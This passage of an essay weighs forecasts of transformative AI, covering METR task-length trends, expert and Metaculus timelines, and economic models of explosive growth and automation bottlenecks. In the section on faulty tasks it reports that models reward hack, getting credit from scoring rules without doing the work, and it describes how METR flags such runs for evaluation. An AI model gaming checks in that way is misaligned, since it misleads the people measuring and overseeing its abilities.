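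Forecasters can also count the same speed-up twice. If AI has already helped shorten the doubling time from seven months to four, then halving the four-month figure because AI doubles the pace of research counts some of that help again. Halving the seven-month figure instead gives three and a half months, close to the rate in METR's latest update.

Mowshowitz reports much discussion of the idea that the main thing AI systems still lack as researchers is "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth trying. An automated coder could speed up experiments without it, but a superhuman AI researcher would need it. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends on an ability that time horizons hardly measure.

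### Cheating, faulty tasks and the limits of the test

Any benchmark can contain mistakes. When METR enlarged its task set, it dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or models could easily get credit without doing the work. Exploiting a scoring rule like this is called reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check.

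How METR scores runs in which a model cheats can affect its estimate more than anything else. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on the scoring. The difference is more than 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. Neither figure is a good starting point for extrapolation, because counting every such run as a failure may understate what the model could have done without cheating, and counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do.

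METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it had in early 2026, because the newest models failed too few of them. The November update includes much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, so as horizons lengthen, the scale is likely to depend more on people's guesses about how long the work would take.

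### Whether test tasks resemble jobs

METR says an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. Its human testers come to each task with little background, as a new employee would, and a person who already knows a project often works much faster. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a computer can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

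Other kinds of work may still follow a similar trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined benchmarks that included self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, although much of the data was less robust. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons across domains, but very different horizon lengths. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

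Naam's figures from inside AI companies are a more serious challenge. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The task lengths estimated by extending METR's trend with the ECI are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, which is 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 35 months if it doubles every seven. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. With a widening gap, the delay has no fixed length, so the benchmark trend can't be used to date progress on real work.

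Changes in what people ask AI to do might account for part of this. As models improve, researchers probably give them harder and vaguer tasks, which would hold down the success rate at any given length. Four months is also short enough for one or two new models to make a large difference. Both are reasons not to extrapolate Naam's slower trend very far, but neither explains the 33-fold gap in the level.

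Tests on real work support Naam's view of the present. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of its employees, even though two have the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

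Training methods may explain why engineering is ahead of judgement. In reinforcement learning, developers can easily reward a program that runs or a proof that passes a check, but it may take months to find out whether a research direction was good. METR's November tests included some work that is similarly hard to judge. Models failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that these results did not surprise him, and he welcomed the move to more creative tests.

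The disagreement is largely about how well ability on tasks that a computer can mark carries over to other tasks. If it carries over well, a trend in coding tasks is an early sign of what models will soon do elsewhere. If it doesn't, time horizons could reach a month or a year while AI still needed people to choose its projects. The date for a superhuman AI researcher would then depend on progress in judgement, which nobody has yet measured over a long period.

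### Expert panels and Metaculus

Most forecasters outside the AI Futures Project expect advanced AI later. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the median forecast for the first "general AI system" was 2032 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public enter and revise predictions. It also cites a 2023 survey in which computer scientists gave even odds that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports median dates of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

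| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, November 2026 | AI that a company would prefer to its best human researchers | 2027 |
| Metaculus, April 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Computer scientists, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | 2050 |

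The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. The institute asked about AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay that for years. Its median dates also assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Including the other 20% would make the dates even later. But a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would presumably work on automating the remaining occupations, so someone who accepts Lifland's date needs a strong reason to expect another twenty years.

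The later forecasts have a poor record on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Metaculus median was 2062 in 2020 and moved 30 years earlier in about six years. If forecasters use new information well, their revisions should go in both directions, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests they were reacting too slowly.

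Experts could underestimate next year's benchmark scores and still be right that general AI is decades away, if benchmarks overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Forecasts of shorter timelines have also been unstable. Lifland's median moved by about three years after a single report on one company, and most of the strongest evidence remains secret.

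## Whether AI capability turns into faster economic growth

If AI can do most of what workers do by the early 2030s, as people who forecast from AI trends expect, world output might grow by 30% a year, or growth might stay close to its present rate. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey expected US growth to stay close to its present rate even if AI progressed rapidly. Economic theory allows both outcomes. Which one occurs depends largely on how many tasks AI leaves to people and how much those tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

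### Workers that a firm can buy

Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on AI that can replace workers, because firms could use their earnings to buy more of it. Labour would become what economists call "accumulable", meaning that the workforce would grow through investment instead of births.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked out how fast output might grow from this effect alone, without any new technology. In their model, output is proportional to *L*^0.7·*K*^0.3, where *L* is the number of workers, human or AI, and *K* is the stock of machines and buildings. The economy saves a share *s* of its output and invests it in both. If an AI system that does one person's work costs *c* dollars, their result implies annual growth of about

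30% × (*s*/0.2) × (15,000/*c*)^0.7

The $15,000 figure combines an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations per second with hardware prices at the time. At that cost, an economy that saved 20% of its output, as Western countries have often done, would grow by 30% a year. If the brain performs 10^16 operations per second, the cost rises to $150,000 and growth falls to about 6%. But the price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace the cost would fall back to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

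The calculation leaves out robots and assumes that chip prices wouldn't rise with demand. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then in the world could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. They also discuss the objection that people would have to consume far more to use the extra output. A country with twice as many people can produce twice as much without anyone getting richer, but AI workers don't buy food or houses. They reply that bringing everyone up to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply its output many times without new inventions.

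AI workers could also do research. Suppose that increasing all workers and machines by 1% raises output by *r*% with existing technology. In the semi-endogenous model, 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by *λ*/*β* percent, which is about 0.32% using Bloom's estimate. The total gain in output is *r* + 0.32 percent. If this is more than 1%, output grows faster than the workers and machines that produce it, the extra output is used to make more of them, and growth accelerates.

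If doubling every worker and machine doubles output, *r* is 1 and the condition holds easily. It fails only if *r* is below 0.68, which could happen if production needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some such limit must eventually apply, but they doubt it would do so soon enough to prevent explosive growth. People have built on only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and sunlight delivers roughly a thousand times as much energy as people use. That leaves room for output to grow about a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently. At 30% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 18 years, so explosive growth could last that long before reaching these limits.

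Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic theory and, like Davidson, find a stronger case for faster growth from AI that can produce goods than from AI that only does research. Fully automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, but automating research might not.

### Feedback between AI and the economy

Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let researchers run more software experiments. Growth can therefore accelerate even if neither field could sustain an acceleration on its own. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a general condition for this acceleration. Their model combines feedback between fields of research with feedback through the economy, where higher output pays for more research.

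Suppose that 1% better software raises yearly progress in software by 0.6%. Progress would have to rise by 1% to keep the percentage growth rate constant, so growth in software alone would slow. Now suppose that 1% better chips also raise yearly progress in software by 0.5%, and that progress in chips depends on chips and software in the same way. When both fields improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. If the effect of each field on the other were only 0.3%, the total would be 0.9% and growth would slow.

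With more fields, the economist puts all these effects into a matrix and calculates its largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the 1.1 in the example. Growth is explosive if this eigenvalue exceeds one. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains this condition more plainly, saying that every dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually bring back more than a dollar of output.

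Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. Full automation of software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The simulation assumes that software research is already fully automated, so it can't be used to predict when that will happen. Its singularity, like Roodman's, is a point the real economy could not reach. But the simulation shows that a small amount of automation outside software may be enough for growth to accelerate if the feedback is strong.

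Whether the feedback is strong enough today is partly a question of measurement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, made a rough estimate for the loop in which better AI helps researchers find better algorithms, which in turn produce better AI. They asked whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability, they multiplied three quantities:

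- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, which is unknown;
- the ECI points gained from better algorithms, about 6.5 for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency.

The product exceeds one if each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort (1/6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching 15% would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain.

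This result could easily change. Estimates of algorithmic progress across all stages of training run as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, if research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the engineers' 9% would exceed it. The gain per ECI point also seems to be rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that the loop could not yet sustain itself in mid-2026, and weaker evidence about 2027.

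Even if AI research began to speed itself up, economic output might not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which help produce goods and services. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could become superhuman at improving code but progress much more slowly at work that is harder to check. The benchmark trend would then accelerate without a matching change in economic growth, unless the faster research also improved the broad capabilities.

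### Models that run from compute to output

Forecasting when explosive growth will start requires connecting these steps to the trend in AI. Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model, later updated by Crox, does this with effective compute. In this model, AI can do a larger share of tasks as training runs get larger. This raises output and speeds up research, and some of the extra output pays for more chips. Epoch AI's GATE model has a similar structure, but its investors choose how much to spend on compute by weighing the cost against future returns, and they pay extra if they expand too quickly.

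In these models, the lag between capability and growth depends on the gap between the effective compute needed to noticeably affect the economy and the amount needed to automate everything. If the gap is small, developers cross it in a few years and growth rises abruptly. Erdil and Besiroglu put the largest plausible gap in studies of this kind at about ten orders of magnitude. The table shows how long developers would take to cross it and how fast output would grow on average if full automation raised output a hundredfold.

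| Annual growth of effective compute | Years to cross ten orders of magnitude | Average annual growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 15-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| 6.5-fold | 12 | 45% |
| 3-fold | 21 | 25% |
| 2-fold | 33 | 15% |

At the fastest rate, growth is explosive even with the largest difference. If investment in compute slows, the same rise in output takes decades and average growth stays below 30%, though annual growth could still pass 30% towards the end. A slowdown in compute would therefore postpone transformative AI and spread its economic effect over a longer period.

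The table leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI. For growth to average 30% a year during a hundredfold rise in output, the rise must take less than about 18 years. A ten-year delay in using AI could therefore matter as much as the compute trend if it also lengthened the transition. A delay that affected all tasks equally would only postpone the transition.

### When some tasks still need people

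The main economic objection to explosive growth is that AI may automate most tasks but not all of them. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, nine on tasks that AI could do and one on a task that needs a person. If AI does its tasks instantly and for free, a worker can spend all ten hours on the remaining task and finish ten products instead of one. Output rises tenfold, but making the AI faster can't raise it any further.

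Even this assumes that everyone can do the remaining task. If that task is surgery and only a tenth of the workers are surgeons, automating the other workers' jobs does not increase the number of operations. Output rises only after some of those workers retrain as surgeons.

The example requires tasks in fixed proportions, but people can often use more of one thing to make up for less of another. A company with cheap AI might test many designs by simulation because it has too few engineers to choose between them. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which is zero when proportions are fixed. If people still do a fraction *f* of tasks and AI does the rest without limit, output rises by a factor of

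(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

as long as *σ* is below one and people can move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of tasks left to people | *σ* = 0 | *σ* = 0.25 | *σ* = 1/3 | *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 25% | 4 | 6.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 10 | 22 | 32 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 | 460 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States. They conclude that automating 90% of tasks could plausibly raise output a hundredfold. But they accept that explosive growth might well not happen if people still did 25% of tasks and the elasticity were about one third. Output could then rise only eightfold, and this would have to happen in less than eight years for growth to average 30% a year.

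The American estimates describe how firms have substituted between existing machines and workers, so they may poorly predict how well cheap AI could make up for scarce human judgement. The table's figures are also upper limits, because they assume unlimited AI, which no firm will have. If AI supplied only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even if every task were automated.

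A bottleneck can also delay growth without preventing it. Suppose firms automate 1% of all tasks each year, a machine makes each automated task 100 times as productive, and *σ* is one third. If *a* is the share of tasks automated so far, output relative to its starting level is

(1 − *a* + *a*·100^(−2/3))^(−1.5)

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Annual growth from automation | Share of spending that goes to automated tasks |
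|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 2.6 | 2.8% | 4% |
| 75% | 6.6 | 5.2% | 12% |
| 90% | 19 | 11% | 29% |
| 100% | 100 | 36% | 100% |

After fifty years, AI does half of all tasks, yet growth is little higher than today's. Automated tasks have become so cheap that they account for only 4% of spending. Growth passes 30% only in the final year. Erdil and Besiroglu show the same pattern and consider it a reason to expect explosive growth, because automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks. A sceptic can argue from the same numbers that growth will look ordinary for decades, and will never explode if people still do a tenth of tasks.

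### Forecasts based on weak links

Charles Jones, who introduced the semi-endogenous growth model, calls these bottlenecks "weak links". In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he accepts that AI and robots might eventually do everything people can, and that growth may well accelerate as a result. But a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, and its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth would accelerate only after AI had taken over the vast majority of such weak links, which delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) stresses that his argument allows for very rapid progress in AI itself.

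A huge gain in coding might raise economic output only slightly. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of one half between software and other inputs, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2% if nothing else changed. This is not an estimate of AI's total effect, because AI might make other work cheaper too.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to base a forecast on weak links. They studied American growth task by task and found that the productivity of machines had risen at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people doing the same kind of work. The gain from automating a task therefore builds slowly. After 20 years, the task is about 80% more productive than if people had kept doing it. They also found that automation accounts for around half of past economic growth, as summarised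 in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

Jones and Tonetti's forecasts, which they call preliminary, vary widely with the assumed pace of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports results in which output is 4% higher by 2040, or less than 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year, and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. The spread suggests that the dispute is about what AI can do and when, as well as about economics, since one weak-link model can give almost no change or very fast growth depending on those assumptions.

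The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* by a shorter route. He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect over ten years by the average saving on that work. With about 4.6% of work affected and a saving of 14.4%, productivity rises by

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.7%

in total over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year. The arithmetic is a useful check on claims about existing AI tools, whose savings people can measure. It says little about AI that could do most jobs, because both numbers would then be much larger and the formula holds only for small changes. If AI affected half of all work and saved the same 14.4%, productivity would still rise by only about 7%, so the size of the saving matters as much as the number of tasks.

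### What AI had changed by 2026

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers adopted AI early and leave records of each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete tasks alone. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

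| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

In software, the gain from AI shrinks at each stage closer to the user, because someone still has to review the code, fit it into a larger program and decide whether to release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which is lower than US estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. If the elasticity were that low across the whole economy, leaving 10% of tasks to people would limit the gain in output to about 22-fold instead of a hundredfold.

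Users seem to have gained even less. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, particularly Apple's. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find the good ones, and the data can't separate these explanations.

A 30% rise in releases would still be a large gain for most industries, equal to about 13 years of growth at 2%. The study isn't a randomised experiment, although its method found no effect when applied to coding tools without AI. It also omits software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be. AI that could review code reliably would remove the bottleneck where much of the gain is now lost, so the low elasticity reflects how developers work today and need not be permanent.

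Evidence from other industries shows even smaller effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which is less than half a percentage point a year for each. Executives may not notice small gains or predict large ones, but their answers are hard to reconcile with an economy already moving towards 30% growth.

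Some of AI's benefit doesn't appear in output figures. Chatbots seem to be worth much more to users than companies earn from them, according to a study that Cunningham and colleagues also cite. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such measurement errors could hide explosive growth, citing an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by only 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014.

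In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that heavy spending on computers had had little effect on measured productivity. The AI results of 2026 may likewise reflect slow adoption. They are evidence that growth doesn't follow capability immediately, but it could still follow after a delay.

### Growth data as a warning

Nordhaus ran seven tests for signs that machines are starting to replace labour throughout the economy. If they were, productivity should grow faster, and owners of machines should receive a growing share of income. Most of the tests found no movement towards explosive growth.

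Nordhaus's data ended long before current AI systems, so the tests need repeating, but new data might not give much warning. In the example of gradual automation above, growth doesn't reach 3% until machines do half of all tasks, and even then they receive only 4% of spending. An economist applying Nordhaus's tests at that point would probably conclude that no singularity was near. If firms automated 1% of tasks a year, that would be correct, because full automation would be fifty years away. At 10% a year, it would be only five years away, although growth would already be far above normal. The tests are therefore more useful as evidence against a sudden explosion that passes through ordinary commerce than against one that starts inside AI companies.

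In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo replied to people who dated AI progress by its effect on world output. Christiano, for example, had defined a slow takeoff as one in which output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo objected that output might still be growing normally at the point of no return, when people lose the chance to change how AI turns out.

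A company could use its best AI for research and keep it from customers, or a government could use it for hacking or weapons. Neither use would have to raise the production of houses, food or medical care, which make up much more of GDP than software does. In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, the economic output that pays for more chips can be a single company's revenue, so AI progress could accelerate without a large effect on the wider economy. They add that AI companies' budgets come largely from investors who are betting on future results, so even revenue may lag behind AI progress.

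The argument shows only that decisive events could come before faster growth. Developers need enormous data centres, and if investors wanted returns before paying for larger ones, AI would have to earn a great deal of money first.

If his argument is right, fast growth would be strong evidence that a decisive event is near, but ordinary growth would be only weak evidence that it isn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the event is less than five years away. She thinks the chance of seeing unusually fast growth by now is 20% if the event is that close and 2% if it isn't. Seeing fast growth would raise her probability to about 81%, while seeing ordinary growth would lower it only to about 26%. A forecaster who expected growth to speed up well before the event would choose numbers that made ordinary growth lower the probability more. The strength of the evidence therefore depends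 on whether growth speeds up before the event, which is the question in dispute.

Data from inside AI companies might give earlier warning. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish more figures of this kind, which GDP and benchmark scores don't provide. Examples include how companies divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

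## Which doubts count against which method

The growth record and the AI trends share so little data that an objection to one often does not apply to the other. Someone who expects current AI methods to stall has good reason to ignore forecasts from compute and benchmarks. But Roodman's curve contains no data about AI, and a stall would not explain why growth sped up in the past or show that it can't do so again.

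| Doubt | Growth record | Training compute | Benchmarks and task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI methods will stall | Unaffected | Removes the date | Removes the date |
| Figures for ancient output are guesses | Weakens the case for one long acceleration | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The industrial revolution was unique | Removes the date and the precedent | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| More output no longer leads to more people | Removes the date, but not the forecast of what AI workers could do | Unaffected | Unaffected |
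| Nobody knows how much compute is enough | Unaffected | Removes the date | Unaffected, unless the forecaster converts scores into compute |
| Test tasks are unlike real work | Unaffected | Weakens any requirement based on test results | Removes the date |
| Money or power for larger training runs will run short | Unaffected | Delays the date | Probably delays the date |
| Some essential tasks will still need people | Makes 30% growth less likely | Leaves the date for the capability, makes 30% growth less likely | Leaves the date for the capability, makes 30% growth less likely |
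| A trend is no guide without a known cause | Weakens the fitted curve | Weakens long extrapolations | Weakens long extrapolations |

Someone who distrusts the ancient figures, such as the population in 5000 BCE, or thinks the industrial revolution could happen only once, can dismiss the growth argument. But neither doubt affects the evidence from benchmarks, such as how long a task a model can finish today.

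People who expect bottlenecks can, without contradiction, accept the whole growth record and every AI trend and still deny that growth will reach 30%. Their doubt is only about growth, and AI could still be transformative in other ways.

A forecaster loses more by rejecting the AI trends than by rejecting the growth record. Without the growth record, she can still forecast a date from AI trends, and loses mainly a reply to people who say transformative AI would be unprecedented. Without the AI trends, she has no good way to estimate a date, because the growth model can't predict when machines will be able to replace researchers, though the growth record still gives her a reason not to put the probability of transformative AI near zero.

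### Whether the growth record persuades anyone

In 2021 a reader told Davidson that Roodman's model would not convince an AI sceptic of much. Growth in the last century doesn't fit the model, so the argument depends on earlier figures. The reader thought economists' best guesses about production in 5000 BCE were "really shaky". He also suspected that people who already believed in transformative AI were inventing a growth model and then calling the result an outside view.

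Davidson did not defend the ancient figures in either of his two replies. In one, he doubted that better price statistics could fix the model. In the other, he responded to the reader's point that population had roughly quadrupled since 1880 without making growth faster. He said that semi-endogenous models predict this, and that they also predict faster growth if AI lets extra output produce extra workers.

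With this reply, the argument no longer depends on the ancient data. A sceptic who rejects every figure before 1700 still has to say what would happen if firms could buy AI systems that do researchers' work. But the argument no longer commits her to any date for transformative AI, and Davidson did not use it to argue for one.

### Whether a trend without a cause is evidence

Some sceptics reject extrapolation whatever the data, and they can point to many past failures. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives the example of the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 how regularly coal output doubled and based a "Law of Acceleration" on it. He later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

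In May 2026, participants in an online forum argued about a much newer trend, the growth of AI companies' revenue. One had argued that this revenue was the most direct evidence for a large economic effect within a decade, and that anyone who expected its growth to slow dramatically had the burden of proof. A sceptic replied with Anthropic's figures. The company's annualised revenue had risen 300-fold, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026. Another 300-fold increase would bring it to $9 trillion in 2029, and a third would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion in 2032, far more than the roughly $111 trillion the whole world produces in a year.

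World output also has a trend, of 3% or 4% a year, and the two trends can't both continue. The sceptic concluded that a forecaster has to decide which trend will break, and can't do so from the charts alone. She needs an account of what causes the growth and what might stop it. The sceptic called extrapolation without such an account mysticism rather than empiricism.

Others replied that nobody was proposing to extend the trend to 2032. One cited a rule of thumb called the Lindy effect, by which a trend with no known cause should continue for about as long as it has already lasted, so three years of revenue growth would justify expecting roughly three more. The sceptic pointed out that the result depends on when one applies the rule, since someone who used it on the closing night of a play would conclude that the run was half over.

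The rule is crude, but it separates modest extrapolations from extravagant ones. METR's series began in 2019, and at recent rates models need only one to three more years to reach month-long tasks. Forecasts require more extrapolation if they assume that the horizon will keep doubling until it covers a working lifetime, or that training compute will grow fivefold a year through the 2030s.

The sceptic reasonably asks for a cause, and some trends are better explained than others. Training compute has grown because companies spent more on chips and ran them for longer, so forecasters can ask when the money will run out. Kremer gave a cause for the acceleration of growth, so economists can tell that this cause stopped operating when richer families began having fewer children. The trend in task length is the least well explained, because it reflects larger training runs, better algorithms and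 more practice on similar tasks, and nobody outside the companies can measure well how much each contributes.

Still, a trend can be evidence without an explanation. A 300-fold rise in revenue is more likely if AI is on its way to doing most work than if it isn't, but perhaps only slightly, because a product with narrow uses or one in a bubble could also earn $30 billion. One of the sceptic's opponents conceded that he was relying on a premise about causes, that language models become more like general AI as they become more useful. Given that premise, revenue of several trillion dollars would be strong evidence, much stronger than $30 billion, because it is hard to see who would pay trillions for anything less than general AI.

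Garfinkel raised a related doubt in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, saying it would be very surprising if one variable, some noise and a few constants could describe ten thousand years of economic history. The reply was that ignoring the details of a case has often improved forecasts. But the research behind that reply supports it best for forecasts of the immediate future, and Roodman's curve has to hold for decades.

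### Thorstad's case against accelerating intelligence

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, asks what sort of growth the boldest AI forecasts require. He rejects the hypothesis that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Ordinary exponential growth is hardly fast enough for this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom therefore used a hyperbolic model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

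Thorstad thinks claims like this start with a low probability and need very strong evidence. He gives four further reasons for doubt:

- Ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold back self-improvement, as it can hold back an economy.
- Physical limits get in the way. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms across.
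- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

Diminishing returns are weaker evidence than they look, because they are compatible with rapid progress. Sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. The doubling continued because companies paid for the extra research. Economists' models of explosive growth also assume that ideas get harder to find. One of Thorstad's defenders accepted that diminishing returns don't settle the matter, and treated them as one reason among several to ask believers for a strong argument.

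Developers may be able to work around bottlenecks in AI research. If they run short of data, they can look for algorithms that learn from less, or use computing power to generate more data. Each substitute has limits, and the dispute over the elasticity of substitution in the wider economy also arises within AI research.

The argument from linear gains depends on the unit of measurement. In chess, each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Measures of language models have the same ambiguity. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly linearly, while the time horizon of largely the same models has grown exponentially.

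Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure that showed consistent exponential improvement, and said nobody had yet offered a plausible one. METR's time horizons, published the following year, are a reasonable candidate, but they don't settle the argument because nobody knows whether an AI that can do tasks twice as long is twice as good at designing its successor. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of how much each point on the index adds to research effort addresses that question more directly, but it can fall above or below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, depending on which plausible inputs are used. A critic of Thorstad had asked what evidence, short of the event itself, could change a sceptic's mind. A higher estimate based on better data should count as such evidence.

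Someone could accept everything in his paper and still expect a general AI system in 2032 and 30% growth some years later. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, and he sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. His reasons count mainly against forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development more and more, such as those with a hyperbolic time horizon. They also count against the infinite output that Roodman's model projects, which Roodman doesn't believe in either.

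### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini argue that technical knowledge can't settle disputes about transformative AI. They find that the two sides, which they call "transformationalists" and "skeptics", disagree on three questions that scientific proof can't answer: whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. Anyone who expects artificial general intelligence soon has to take a favourable view of all three, which Fisher and Severini consider a heavy burden.

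Sceptics also extrapolate from past trends. Theodore Modis, a critic of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, holds that anything subject to competition eventually follows an S-curve and levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini report that about 92% of Americans were online twenty years later and that the share was still rising. An S-curve suits a percentage, which can't exceed 100, but nobody knows where the ceiling is for technology as a whole, so a forecaster who uses an S-curve there is assuming the levelling off that the forecast is supposed to establish.

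The burden Fisher and Severini describe is heaviest for people who say transformative AI is inevitable. A forecaster who gives it a 30% chance by 2040 only has to believe that current trends may last a few more years and that this may be enough, not that technology will grow exponentially forever. Fisher and Severini say every position has to answer their three questions, so someone who puts the chance at 1% has to defend an answer too.

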